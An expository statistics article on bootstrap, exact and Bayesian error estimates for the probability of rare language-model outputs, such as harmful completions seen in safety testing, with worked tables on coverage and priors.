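# Bootstrap and Bayesian error estimates for the probabilities of rare language model outputs

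## What is estimated, and why rarity makes its error hard to know

Rare-event estimation for language models tries to measure the probability of outputs that a model produces very seldom, perhaps once in a million responses or less. Any such estimate comes from a finite number of samples, so it needs an error bar to show how far it may be from the true probability. The bootstrap and Bayesian inference are two general ways to compute one. Both work well when data are plentiful, but a million samples may include only three instances of a very rare output, or none.

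The outputs that worry developers most tend to be rare, partly by design. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that freshly trained models often produce undesirable text, which developers then make improbable with further training and guardrails. The undesirable outputs that remain are in the tail of the model's distribution, which ordinary testing seldom samples.

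### A distribution over completions

A language model, as Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues describe it in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), is a function from a string of text to a probability distribution over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To answer a prompt, software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and carries on until the model emits an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The text generated in this way is a completion. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

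P(x₁ … xₘ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₘ | prompt, x₁ … xₘ₋₁)

A completion of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 therefore has probability 0.01. Long completions are all improbable taken singly (a hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about 10⁻³⁰), so the rarity of one exact text is seldom of interest. The quantity of interest is the total probability of every completion that has some property, such as containing instructions for a weapon. Let f(x) equal 1 if completion x has the property and 0 if it does not. The event probability p is the expectation of f:

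p = E[f(x)] = Σ f(x) P(x | prompt)

The sum runs over all possible completions. Software can compute P(x | prompt) exactly for any one of them, but it cannot compute the whole sum, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of a hundred tokens. The sum therefore has to be estimated from a sample of completions, and the estimate needs error bars because it varies from sample to sample.

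The probability p is defined only once the experimenter has fixed the model, the prompt or distribution of prompts, and the temperature. Chatterji and colleagues mention that OpenAI occasionally updates both the weights behind ChatGPT and the standing instructions that accompany each query, and either change can alter p. If the experimenter draws prompts from a distribution instead of using one fixed prompt, p is the average probability over that distribution. Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the token distribution before each draw. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so p is exactly 0 or 1 for a fixed prompt, and any uncertainty has to come from the prompts. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports experiments at temperature 0 with random prompts, including strings of hexadecimal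 characters and fragments of Python code. In these experiments, p was the probability that a random prompt would make the model output one chosen token next.

The definition of p also includes the length limit, since a story cut off at 50 tokens has less room for a given word than one cut off at 500. It also includes the grader, which is the rule, person or second model that decides whether f is 0 or 1. ARC suggests that one could formalise "writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its answer with a yes. This makes p precise, but p then depends on GPT-4's answers as well as on the code.

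### Why one in a billion can matter

The expected number of completions with the property among N completions is N × p. Chatterji and colleagues report that people sent 2,627 million messages a day to ChatGPT on its consumer plans in June 2025. At one completion per message, a property with p = 10⁻⁶ would appear about 2,600 times a day, and one with p = 10⁻⁹ two or three times a day. Use has grown since then. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Even one completion per user per week would now produce about 1,200 occurrences a week at p = 10⁻⁶.

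Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts pre-release evaluations on thousands of examples with deployed models that may process billions of queries a day. A test of 10,000 completions has about a 1% chance of containing even one example of a property with p = 10⁻⁶. Multiplying N × p assumes that p is an average over the prompts people really send, so a probability measured on one test prompt cannot simply be multiplied by a day's traffic.

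The expected number of occurrences is proportional to p, so if the true p is ten times the estimate, the expected count is also ten times what the estimate implies. The error of a rare-event estimate must therefore be judged as a fraction of p.

### The error of a hit rate

The plainest way to estimate p is direct sampling: draw n independent completions from the unmodified model, count the k that have the property (the hits), and report k/n. Each completion contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, and such a variable has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent ones has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between k/n and p, and dividing it by p gives the relative standard error:

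standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

When p is small, the relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of completions and np is the expected number of hits. Precision therefore depends on how many hits the experiment collects, and the other completions contribute almost nothing beyond the denominator. A relative standard error of 10% requires np = 100. If p is 10⁻⁶, that means 10⁸ completions, or 20 billion generated tokens at 200 tokens each. Halving the error requires four times as many completions.

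| Event probability p | Chance of any hit in a test of 10,000 | Completions for 10% relative standard error | Expected occurrences per day in 2,627 million completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 63% | 10⁶ | 262,700 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 10⁸ | 2,627 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.01% | 10¹⁰ | 26 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.001% | 10¹¹ | 2.6 |

These errors are small in absolute terms but large relative to p. With a million completions and p = 10⁻⁶, the standard error is also 10⁻⁶, which is only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point but as large as p itself. A range from 0 to 10⁻⁴ would be extremely narrow in an opinion poll, but here it includes both zero and a hundred times the true rate. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, therefore treat an interval for a tiny p as meaningful only if its half-width is small relative to both p and the estimate. They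 find that the standard textbook interval has a relative half-width of order 1/√k, which is the formula above with the observed number of hits in place of the expected number.

The sample size needed for a given precision depends on p, which is unknown. An experimenter can instead fix the number of hits in advance and sample until reaching it. Bai and Lam also analyse this design, and give 30 hits as an example of a target. At p = 10⁻⁶, reaching that target takes 30 million completions on average, but the experimenter cannot know beforehand whether it will take 30 million or 30 billion.

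### Bias, variance and coverage

A single estimate can be close to the truth or far from it by luck, so statisticians judge a method by how it would perform over many repetitions of the whole experiment. Bias is the average estimate over those repetitions minus the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their average, and the standard error is the square root of the variance.

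When n is fixed in advance, k/n is unbiased however small p is, but its individual estimates can still be useless when p is small. ARC chose target tokens with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which it had established with far larger samples, and limited each estimation method to the equivalent of about 65,000 model runs. For a token with probability 10⁻⁹, direct sampling with that many runs would return zero in all but about one experiment in 15,000. In that one experiment, it would return 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 15,000 times too high.

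A small bias can be tolerable when the random error is much larger. If sampling stops at the 30th hit, after N completions, the estimate 30/N is on average about 3% too high, because runs that finish early overshoot by more than late ones undershoot. The random error is nearly 20%.

A confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that should contain the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, commonly 95%. Its coverage is the actual share. Bai and Lam call an interval valid if its coverage is at least the stated level. They add that validity alone is easy to achieve, since the range from 0 to 1 always contains p.

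The textbook 95% interval is k/n plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, where the standard error is calculated using k/n in place of the unknown p. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed. If p = 10⁻⁶ and we sample a million completions, the expected number of hits is one, but 37% of such experiments produce none. The estimate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the interval is a single point that excludes the true value. Adding up the binomial probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain p gives an actual coverage of about 63%, not 95%.

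Bai and Lam argue that it is circular to trust the interval only when k, the number of hits, is large enough. The Berry-Esseen theorem limits how wrong the normal approximation can be. In the simplified case where the variance is known, the error in the coverage of a one-sided bound is at most about 0.47/√(np). That limit is 0.09 when np is 30, but 0.47 when np is 1, which is too large for the bound to be of much use. The experimenter does not know np, however. Observing 30 hits suggests that np is near 30, but that inference relies on the same kind of approximation.

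This matters more when there are few hits, as we can see from binomial probabilities, which need no normal approximation. If np were 15, thirty or more hits would appear in fewer than one experiment in a thousand, so thirty hits narrow np down fairly well. After a single hit, values of np that differ by a factor of forty are both believable. An np of 0.1 produces at least one hit in about 10% of experiments, and an np of 4 produces one or none in about 9%.

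### What a bootstrap and a Bayesian analysis do

The bootstrap uses the observed data as a stand-in for the distribution they came from. It draws n items with replacement from the n observed ones, recomputes the estimate on this new sample, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the recomputed values estimates the error, and their percentiles can serve as the ends of a confidence interval.

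A Bayesian analysis treats p as uncertain. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible the analyst considers each value of p before seeing the data. It then reweights each value by how probable that value makes the observed hits. The result is the posterior distribution, and a 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

Credible intervals and confidence intervals are often similar when there are many hits, but they are defined differently. A credible interval gives a range for p based on one data set and one prior. A confidence interval is defined by its coverage, which is how often the procedure's intervals would contain the true p if the experiment were repeated with p fixed. A credible interval can have very poor coverage if its prior puts little weight near the true p, so computing its coverage is a sensible check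 on the prior.

### Some hits, no hits, and hits from a biased sampler

The usefulness of either method depends heavily on what the sampling has produced. When direct sampling yields between about three and fifty hits, the bootstrap has hits to resample, and the analyst can compare its result with the exact interval, computed from binomial probabilities, or with the Wilson interval, a more reliable variant of the textbook interval. Dorman and colleagues use Wilson intervals for their direct samples.

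Often there are no hits. A million completions without one are strong evidence against a p of 10⁻⁵, but they hardly distinguish 10⁻⁸ from 10⁻¹², since the chance of seeing no hits is 99% for the first and practically 100% for the second. The data give only an upper limit on p, so any estimate below it must rely on a prior or some other assumption about the model. Such assumptions can occasionally be very good. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code. Treating the codes as random nevertheless gives the probability of that code, about 2⁻²⁵⁶, but such a clear argument is rarely available for language models.

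Changing the sampler may also produce hits. In importance sampling, the experimenter draws from a distribution in which hits are common and weights each sample to correct for the change. ARC found that its two importance-sampling methods gave better estimates than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and that both kinds outperformed direct sampling. But when samples are weighted, k hits no longer guarantee a relative error of 1/√k, even if k is in the thousands, because a few heavily weighted samples can supply most of the estimate. If the samples come from a Markov chain, in which each text is a modified version of the one before, they are also correlated, and a thousand of them may carry only as much information as a few dozen independent ones. Dorman and colleagues face both problems in their study of TinyStories, a small model trained on children's stories, and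 use a bootstrap to compute the error bars.

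## Resampling a handful of hits

The bootstrap comes from Efron's *Bootstrap Methods* (1979). For n independent completions that include k hits, it works as follows:

1. List the results as n − k zeros and k ones.
2. Draw n entries from the list at random, returning each one before the next draw. These entries form one resample, in which some completions appear several times and others not at all.
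3. Count the hits in the resample and divide by n.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least a thousand times.
5. Sort the results. The 95% percentile interval runs from the value 2.5% of the way up the sorted list to the value 97.5% of the way up.

The entries must be independent, so the analyst has to keep completions of the same prompt, or successive texts from a Markov chain, together when resampling.

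The bootstrap substitutes the sample for the distribution it came from. If the two had exactly the same proportions, resamples would vary just as fresh samples do. Davison (2021), in his lecture notes *Bootstrap Methods and their Application*, calls this substitution a "heroic assumption". The assumption is close to true with several hundred hits, but with three, k/n may easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the resamples vary around the wrong value.

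### The resampled count is binomial

The bootstrap needs no simulation for yes-or-no data, Efron's "simplest possible example" of the method. Each draw in step 2 independently picks a hit with probability k/n, so the number of hits in a resample follows the Binomial(n, k/n) distribution. Dividing its standard deviation by n gives √((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n), the textbook standard error again.

When k is much smaller than n, this binomial distribution is almost the same as a Poisson distribution with mean k:

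P(j hits in a resample) ≈ e⁻ᵏ kʲ / j!

The percentiles of the resampled count therefore depend only on k, and the analyst divides them by n to get the interval. With ten hits, the 2.5th percentile is 4 and the 97.5th is 17, so the interval runs from 4/n to 17/n. For a million completions, that is 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵.

With one hit, about 37% of resamples contain no hits, 37% contain one, 18% two, 6% three and 2% four or more. The percentile interval is [0, 3/n]. Its lower end cannot be right, because a hit would be impossible if p were 0.

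With no hits, the list contains only zeros, and so does every resample. The bootstrap interval is then [0, 0], whether the experimenter drew ten completions or ten million. A language model sampled at an ordinary temperature gives nearly every text some probability, so p is rarely exactly zero and this interval almost always excludes it.

These cases put a ceiling on the coverage. A sample of n completions contains no hits with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np), and every such sample produces an interval that excludes p. Even if the interval were right for every other sample, its coverage could not exceed

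1 − exp(−np)

The bootstrap interval's coverage can be at most about 10% when np is 0.1, 39% when it is 0.5 and 63% when it is 1, the same as for the textbook interval at np = 1. Coverage of 95% requires np to be at least 3. A simulation in *First-Crossing Reduction and Inference for No-Rescue Effects under Deterministic Rescue* (2026), a statistics paper about patients who receive rescue treatment, agrees closely. Of 20,000 simulated samples with np = 0.5, 60.5% had no hits, and the bootstrap's upper limit reached the true probability in 39.5%.

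Coverage is still erratic above np = 3. The interval after one hit ends at 3/n, so it misses p once np exceeds 3. Calculated with Poisson probabilities, coverage drops from about 94% just below np = 3 to about 80% just above it.

### Exact intervals, Wilson intervals and the rule of three

The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution to find the values of p that could plausibly have produced the observed count, whereas the bootstrap uses it to find which counts are likely when p is fixed at k/n. The upper end of the exact interval is the p at which k or fewer hits would appear in only 2.5% of experiments, and its lower end is the p at which k or more would appear in only 2.5%.

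After one hit, the lower end of the exact 95% interval is the p that gives a 2.5% chance of at least one hit, about 0.025/n. The upper end is the p that gives a 2.5% chance of one hit or none, about 5.6/n. The upper end of the percentile interval is 3/n, a little over half that.

After no hits, the lower end is 0 and the upper end solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which gives about 3.7/n. An analyst who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% error on that side:

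(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent completions contain no hits, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. A million completions without a hit give a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶. To show with the same confidence that p is below 10⁻⁹, an experimenter needs three billion completions without a hit.

The Wilson interval contains every p for which the observed rate k/n lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error computed from that p instead of from k/n. When k = 0, the condition is approximately p ≤ 1.96√(p/n), so the upper end is about 1.96²/n, or 3.8/n.

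The table compares these intervals for small p and includes the studentized bootstrap, a refinement explained below. Values are in multiples of 1/n, so a researcher with a million completions would divide them by a million.

| Hits k | Percentile bootstrap | Studentized bootstrap | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.8 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 to no limit | 0.18 to 5.7 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
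| 3 | 0 to 7 | 0.4 to no limit | 1.0 to 8.8 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 5 | 1 to 10 | 1.5 to 13.9 | 2.1 to 11.7 | 1.6 to 11.7 |
| 10 | 4 to 17 | 4.6 to 19.5 | 5.4 to 18.4 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 30 | 20 to 41 | 20.6 to 42.2 | 21.0 to 42.8 | 20.2 to 42.8 |

The upper end of the percentile interval is too low in every row. With one hit, the exact limit is nearly twice as high, but by 30 hits the difference is about 4%, which hardly matters. For a safety estimate, an upper end that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it understates how common the harmful output might be.

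### Validity and width when p is tiny

The exact interval is valid for every n and p, but its coverage is usually higher than 95%, because hit counts are whole numbers and the method cannot leave out exactly 2.5% on each side. Bai and Lam find it the tightest of the valid intervals they compare.

A 95% Wilson interval can contain the true probability less than 95% of the time. After one hit in n samples, the interval starts at about 0.18/n. If the true probability p is just below 0.18/n, about 16% of experiments produce at least one hit, and all their intervals start above p, so coverage is only 84%. The exact interval avoids this by starting at 0.025/n after one hit.

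Bai and Lam simulated 100,000 experiments at p = 10⁻⁶ for each of several sample sizes. With five expected hits, the textbook interval contained p in 87% of experiments, the Wilson interval in 96% and the exact interval in 98%. With 30 expected hits, the figures were 93%, 94% and 96%, respectively. Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval when the stated confidence must be guaranteed, and Wilson otherwise.

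The ends of the exact interval have no simple formula, so it is hard to tell from them how its width depends on the number of hits. Bai and Lam therefore derived two other valid intervals with explicit formulas, one of them from Chernoff's inequality, which limits the chance that a count falls far from its mean. For 95% confidence, its upper end is

(k + L + √(L² + 2kL)) / n, where L = ln 40 ≈ 3.7

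This gives 49/n after 30 hits, compared with 42.8/n for the exact interval, and Bai and Lam do not recommend it in practice. They use the formulas to show how far the approximate intervals are from valid ones. The upper end of the textbook interval differs from that of the Wilson interval, and from a valid limit based on the Berry-Esseen theorem, by only a constant times 1/n. At 100 hits, the textbook interval runs from 80.4/n to 119.6/n and the exact one from 81.4/n to 121.6/n. The choice of method moves the ends by one or two hits, much less than the sampling error of about 20 hits in either direction.

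McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, base the choice of interval on the precision a study needs. They define the relative margin of error as the interval's half-width divided by p, and recommend planning for a value between 0.1 and 0.5. Under the textbook formula, a relative margin of ε requires about 3.84/ε² expected hits, which is about 15 hits for a margin of 0.5 and 384 for a margin of 0.1. At p = 10⁻⁶, those hits require about 15 million and 384 million completions. The calculation needs an initial guess at p, which they take from earlier studies or expert knowledge.

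McGrath and Burke then look for the sample size beyond which an interval's coverage stays within one percentage point of 95% and its relative margin stays at or below 0.5. At p = 10⁻⁶, the Wilson interval needs 29 million completions, the textbook interval 74 million and the exact interval 100 million. The exact interval needs the most because they also count coverage above 96% as a failure. A developer who wants a safe upper limit would have little reason to object to the extra coverage.

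McGrath and Burke conclude that the four intervals they compare perform much alike once a study must meet the relative margin. The textbook interval has its worst coverage in small samples, where every other interval is too wide to be useful. Their conclusion is sound advice for planning an experiment but less helpful to someone who has already used up the sampling budget and found two hits. The exact upper limit is then 7.2/n, which may be enough to show that the property is rarer than some threshold, even though the relative margin is well above 1.

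### All-zero samples of graded scores

Binomial formulas don't apply when the grader returns a score instead of a yes or no. In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compare versions of a language model by the difference between the scores of their responses to the same prompt. Identical responses have a difference of exactly zero, so a non-zero difference can be a rare event when the versions are nearly the same.

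Zhang and colleagues tested several intervals on synthetic data with known averages, using 2,000 simulated experiments for each condition and sample sizes from 8 to 64. When every sampled difference was zero, the ordinary bootstrap interval and the Student interval (the textbook interval with a correction for small samples) were both [0, 0]. They point out that this is correct if the true difference is zero, but they do not treat an observed standard error of zero as proof that the scores never vary.

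Empirical Bernstein intervals do not collapse. They require scores with known limits, and for scores between 0 and 1 a common 95% version has the half-width

√(2V ln 80 / n) + 7 ln 80 / (3(n − 1))

where V is the variance of the observed scores. The first term measures the variation in the sample. The second depends only on n and the range of possible scores, and allows for extreme scores that have not yet appeared. If all the scores are zero, V is zero but the second term still gives an upper limit of about 10.2/n.

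That limit is nearly three times the exact one, so the method is needlessly loose for yes-or-no data. When hits are rare, the second term is larger than the first until there are about twelve hits. The extra width persists in large samples. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that empirical Bernstein intervals were more than twice as wide as Student intervals at n = 2,000, and that the ratio tends to 1.51 as n grows. At that limiting ratio, they need 2.28 times as many observations to reach the same width.

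Zhang and colleagues also use the exact interval indirectly when many differences between graded scores are exactly zero. Their scores run from 1 to 10, so two scores differ by at most 9, and the average difference is at most 9 times the probability that the two responses differ. After 64 pairs of identical responses, the exact upper limit on that probability is 5.6%, which limits the average difference to about 0.5. Lowering that limit to 0.05 takes 663 identical pairs.

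### What the refinements of the bootstrap can repair

Davison separates simulation error, which comes from using a finite number of resamples, from statistical error, which comes from the difference between the sample and the true distribution. More resamples reduce only the simulation error. For hit counts, the binomial formula already gives the result of infinitely many resamples, and coverage still cannot exceed 1 − exp(−np).

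**Parametric and smoothed versions.** A parametric bootstrap fits a family of distributions to the data and resamples from the fitted distribution. For independent yes-or-no results, the only choice is a coin flip with probability k/n of a hit, so the number of hits in each resample is again Binomial(n, k/n). A smoothed bootstrap adds a small amount of random noise to each resampled value, which makes sense for continuous measurements but not for zeros and ones. Efron's version scales the noise by the sample's standard deviation, so it adds nothing to a list of zeros. Noise of a fixed size would give an interval of positive width, but that width would depend on the noise the analyst chose.

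**Studentized intervals.** The studentized bootstrap, or bootstrap t, corrects for the link between a hit rate and its standard error. Samples with unusually few hits also give unusually small standard errors, so their estimates are both too low and apparently too precise. The method computes, for every resample, the difference between its hit rate and the original one, divided by the resample's own standard error. For rare hits, a resample with j hits has the value

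t = (j − k)/√j

The analyst takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t and multiplies them by the original standard error, √k/n. Subtracting the results from k/n gives the upper and lower ends of the interval. With ten hits, the percentiles come from resamples with 4 and 17 hits, where t is −3 and 1.70. The interval is then 4.6/n to 19.5/n, which is closer to the exact interval than the percentile interval is.

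With one to three hits, the method fails in another way. A resample without hits has a standard error of zero, so its t is minus infinity. Such resamples make up 37% of the total when k = 1 and 5% when k = 3. Both shares exceed 2.5%, so the interval has no upper limit. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, found infinite intervals even with 19 observations of a count whose mean was 1. Owen's remedy gives each observation a random positive weight, much as the Bayesian bootstrap does, so that none drops out. This keeps the intervals finite unless all the observations are equal, as they are with no hits. In that case, Owen takes the interval to be a single point.

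The usual theoretical argument for studentizing is that it makes coverage errors shrink faster as n grows. Davison says it reduces the error of the bootstrap approximation from order 1/√n to order 1/n. *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (2026) aims to reduce the coverage error of two-sided intervals from order 1/n to order 1/n². These rates are much less useful when hits are rare. The leading error is proportional to the skewness of the data divided by √n, and the skewness of a rare yes-or-no variable is about 1/√p, so the ratio is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of hits. By this measure, a million completions with four expected hits are about as far from normal as a quarter of a million with p four times as large. Owen adds that a standard assumption of the theory excludes whole-number data such as counts.

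Owen also quotes other statisticians' simulation-based rule that a Student interval needs at least (5.66 × skewness)² observations for 94% coverage. For a rare event, this means np ≥ 32, close to the familiar target of 30 hits.

**Bias-corrected intervals.** The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap adjusts which percentiles of the resampled estimate form the ends of the interval. One of its two corrections depends on the share of resamples that fall below the original estimate. With ten hits, an eighth of all resamples contain exactly ten, so the result depends on how the formula treats ties. Owen's formula leaves them out and gives an interval of 4/n to 17/n, the same as the percentile interval. Davison's formula includes them and gives 6/n to 19/n. With no hits, the other correction is zero divided by zero, so the interval is undefined. In tests with samples of 2 to 20, Owen found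 that BCa intervals were shorter than studentized ones but often had coverage far below the stated level.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, proposes adding one invented hit and one invented miss to the data before resampling. Anglin tested this on true proportions from 0.5 to 0.95 with 10 to 250 observations. At 0.95, misses are the rarer result, and a sample of 20 contains only one on average. The percentile bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage at that proportion, and BCa helped only partly, but adding the invented observations kept coverage at or above 95%.

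Anglin's proportions are far from one in a million, but the Poisson calculation extends the method to probabilities that small. When a sample has no hits, the extended list contains one invented hit, so the interval is [0, 3/n]. With this method, coverage is at least about 92% for every np up to 5, much better than with the ordinary bootstrap. But the improvement comes from the invented hit, and two invented hits would have given [0, 5/n]. The analyst has in effect added a prior, and can defend the result only by justifying that choice or by checking the interval's coverage.

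If none of n sampled outputs is a hit, any resample of the results also contains only zeros, so the spread of the resamples is zero regardless of n. The exact interval does depend on n, because it is calculated from the probability of getting n zeros in a row for each possible p.

### Sampling until a target number of hits

Sampling until a preset number of hits is reached rules out the zero-hit case. The random quantity is then N, the number of completions needed. In Bai and Lam's simulations, the exact interval for this design had almost exactly 95% coverage even with a target of five hits. It is less conservative than the exact interval for a fixed n because N varies in much finer steps than a hit count does.

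The upper end of the new interval is the p at which 2.5% of experiments would need N or more completions to reach the target. With a target of 30 hits, this happens when the first N − 1 completions contain at most 29. The upper end is therefore 41.7/N, slightly lower than the 42.8/n for 30 hits in a fixed sample of n completions. The lower end is 20.2 divided by the number of completions in both designs.

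The ranking of the approximate intervals reverses under this design. With a target of five hits, the textbook interval covered p in 95.7% of Bai and Lam's simulations, and the Wilson interval in only 92.5%. By 30 hits, both were within half a percentage point of 95%. An interval that works well for a fixed n may therefore be a poor choice when the number of hits is fixed. The bootstrap has to match the design too, and resampling individual completions would let the number of hits vary. The analyst should instead resample the waiting times from one hit to the next, which are the independent units.

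To keep this design from running indefinitely, the experimenter can set a maximum number of completions in advance without losing the guarantee. The ordinary exact interval for a fixed n applies if the run reaches the maximum before the target, and the interval for N applies otherwise. This works because all possible outcomes fall into one order, from no hits at the maximum to 30 hits in the first 30 completions, and both formulas compute their probabilities along that order. If a run with a maximum of 100 million completions ended with no hits, the experimenter could still report an upper limit of 3.7 × 10⁻⁸.

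## Bayesian estimates from few hits or none

After a run with no hits, the exact interval gives only an upper limit on p. A Bayesian analysis gives a posterior distribution, which also shows which values below that limit are more believable. But the analyst must first choose a prior, and with no hits that choice can change the estimate of p by many orders of magnitude.

### The beta-binomial update

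The usual prior for an unknown probability is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density at p is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

The positive numbers a and b set its shape, and its mean is a/(a + b). The probability of k hits in n independent completions is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Bayes' theorem multiplies this by the prior density:

posterior ∝ pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

With a Beta(a, b) prior and k hits in n completions, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Each hit adds 1 to the first parameter and each miss adds 1 to the second, so the prior acts like earlier data with a hits and b misses. The posterior mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n). In a test of 10,000 completions, one or two extra misses from the prior barely change this estimate, but one extra hit, or even half of one, changes it a lot when k is 0 or 1.

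Analysts who want a neutral prior have several candidates. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), has the same density everywhere between 0 and 1, so it puts 99.99% of its probability on values of p above 10⁻⁴. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), comes from a rule that gives equivalent answers whether the analyst works with p or with a transformation of it, such as its logarithm. It puts more probability near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does, but still only 0.6% below 10⁻⁴. Beta(0.01, 1) is so concentrated near zero that half its probability is below 10⁻³⁰.

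A log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to 1/p, gives every factor of ten the same probability, so p is as likely to be between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ as between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². It suits someone who does not know even the order of magnitude of p. The analyst has to cut the prior off at some smallest value, because infinitely many factors of ten lie between zero and any positive number.

### No hits in 10,000 completions

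With a uniform prior, the posterior after n misses is Beta(1, n + 1), and the probability that p exceeds x is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of about 3.0/n, which is the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior gives 1.9/n, and a Beta(0.01, 1) prior gives about 0.003/n. The table shows what each prior implies after 10,000 completions without a hit.

| Prior | Posterior median of p | 95% upper limit on p | Probability of no hits in the next million |
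|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 10% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 4.5 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 95% |
| Log-uniform above 10⁻⁶ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 5% |
| Log-uniform above 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 58% |
| Log-uniform above 10⁻¹² | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% |

All six rows use the same data. These data are strong evidence against values of p well above 10⁻⁴, but they change the relative odds of any two values below 10⁻⁶ by at most 1%. They limit p only from above, so the posterior below 10⁻⁶ has almost the same shape as the prior.

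In the log-uniform rows, lowering the cutoff from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² reduces the upper limit by a factor of about three and the median by a factor of about a thousand. No feasible test could show which cutoff is right. As the cutoff goes to zero, so does the upper limit, whatever the sample size. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) met the same difficulty with failure rates in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They tried to represent complete ignorance by shrinking both parameters of the prior to zero, but with no failures the result was not a probability distribution.

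A beta prior with a tiny value of *a* can look uninformative but make a strong claim. Breitung and Maes (2015), in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, recall a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported one failing. In a beta-binomial analysis, that conclusion corresponds to *a* = 0.

### How quickly the priors come to agree

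The first hit removes most of the disagreement between the priors. When p is small, the 95% upper limit depends almost entirely on a + k, so the difference between a = 0.01 and a = 1 matters less as k grows. The table gives upper limits in multiples of 1/n. The log-uniform column uses a cutoff of 10⁻⁹ and n = 10,000.

| Hits k | Uniform | Jeffreys | Beta(0.01, 1) | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
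| 0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| 30 | 40.7 | 40.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 |

The largest limit is about 900 times the smallest when there are no hits, 1.6 times after one hit and 1.03 times after thirty. The log-uniform prior's cutoff stops mattering after the first hit, provided it is far below 1/n. That hit multiplies the density by p, which cancels the prior's 1/p and leaves the same posterior that a uniform prior gives after no hits.

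Like Bayesian limits, the ends of the exact interval are percentiles of beta distributions. After k hits, the upper end is a percentile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), which is the uniform-prior posterior with one miss removed. The lower end is a percentile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), which is the same posterior with one hit removed instead. A Jeffreys interval, whose prior adds half a hit at both ends, lies inside the exact one.

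### The Bayesian bootstrap

Rubin (1981), in *The Bayesian Bootstrap*, offered a form of resampling whose output is a posterior distribution. It keeps every completion in every round but gives each one a random weight:

1. Draw n independent random numbers from an exponential distribution, one for each completion.
2. Divide each number by their total, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Add up the weights of the hits. This is one simulated value of p.
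4. Repeat thousands of times and read off the percentiles.

With k hits in n samples, the simulated values of p follow Beta(k, n − k), the posterior for a beta prior with a = b = 0. After one hit, the 95% interval runs from 0.025/n to 3.7/n, compared with 0 to 3/n for the ordinary percentile bootstrap. The lower end is above zero because the hit's weight is never zero. With no hits, every simulated p is zero however the weights vary, because p is the total weight on the hits.

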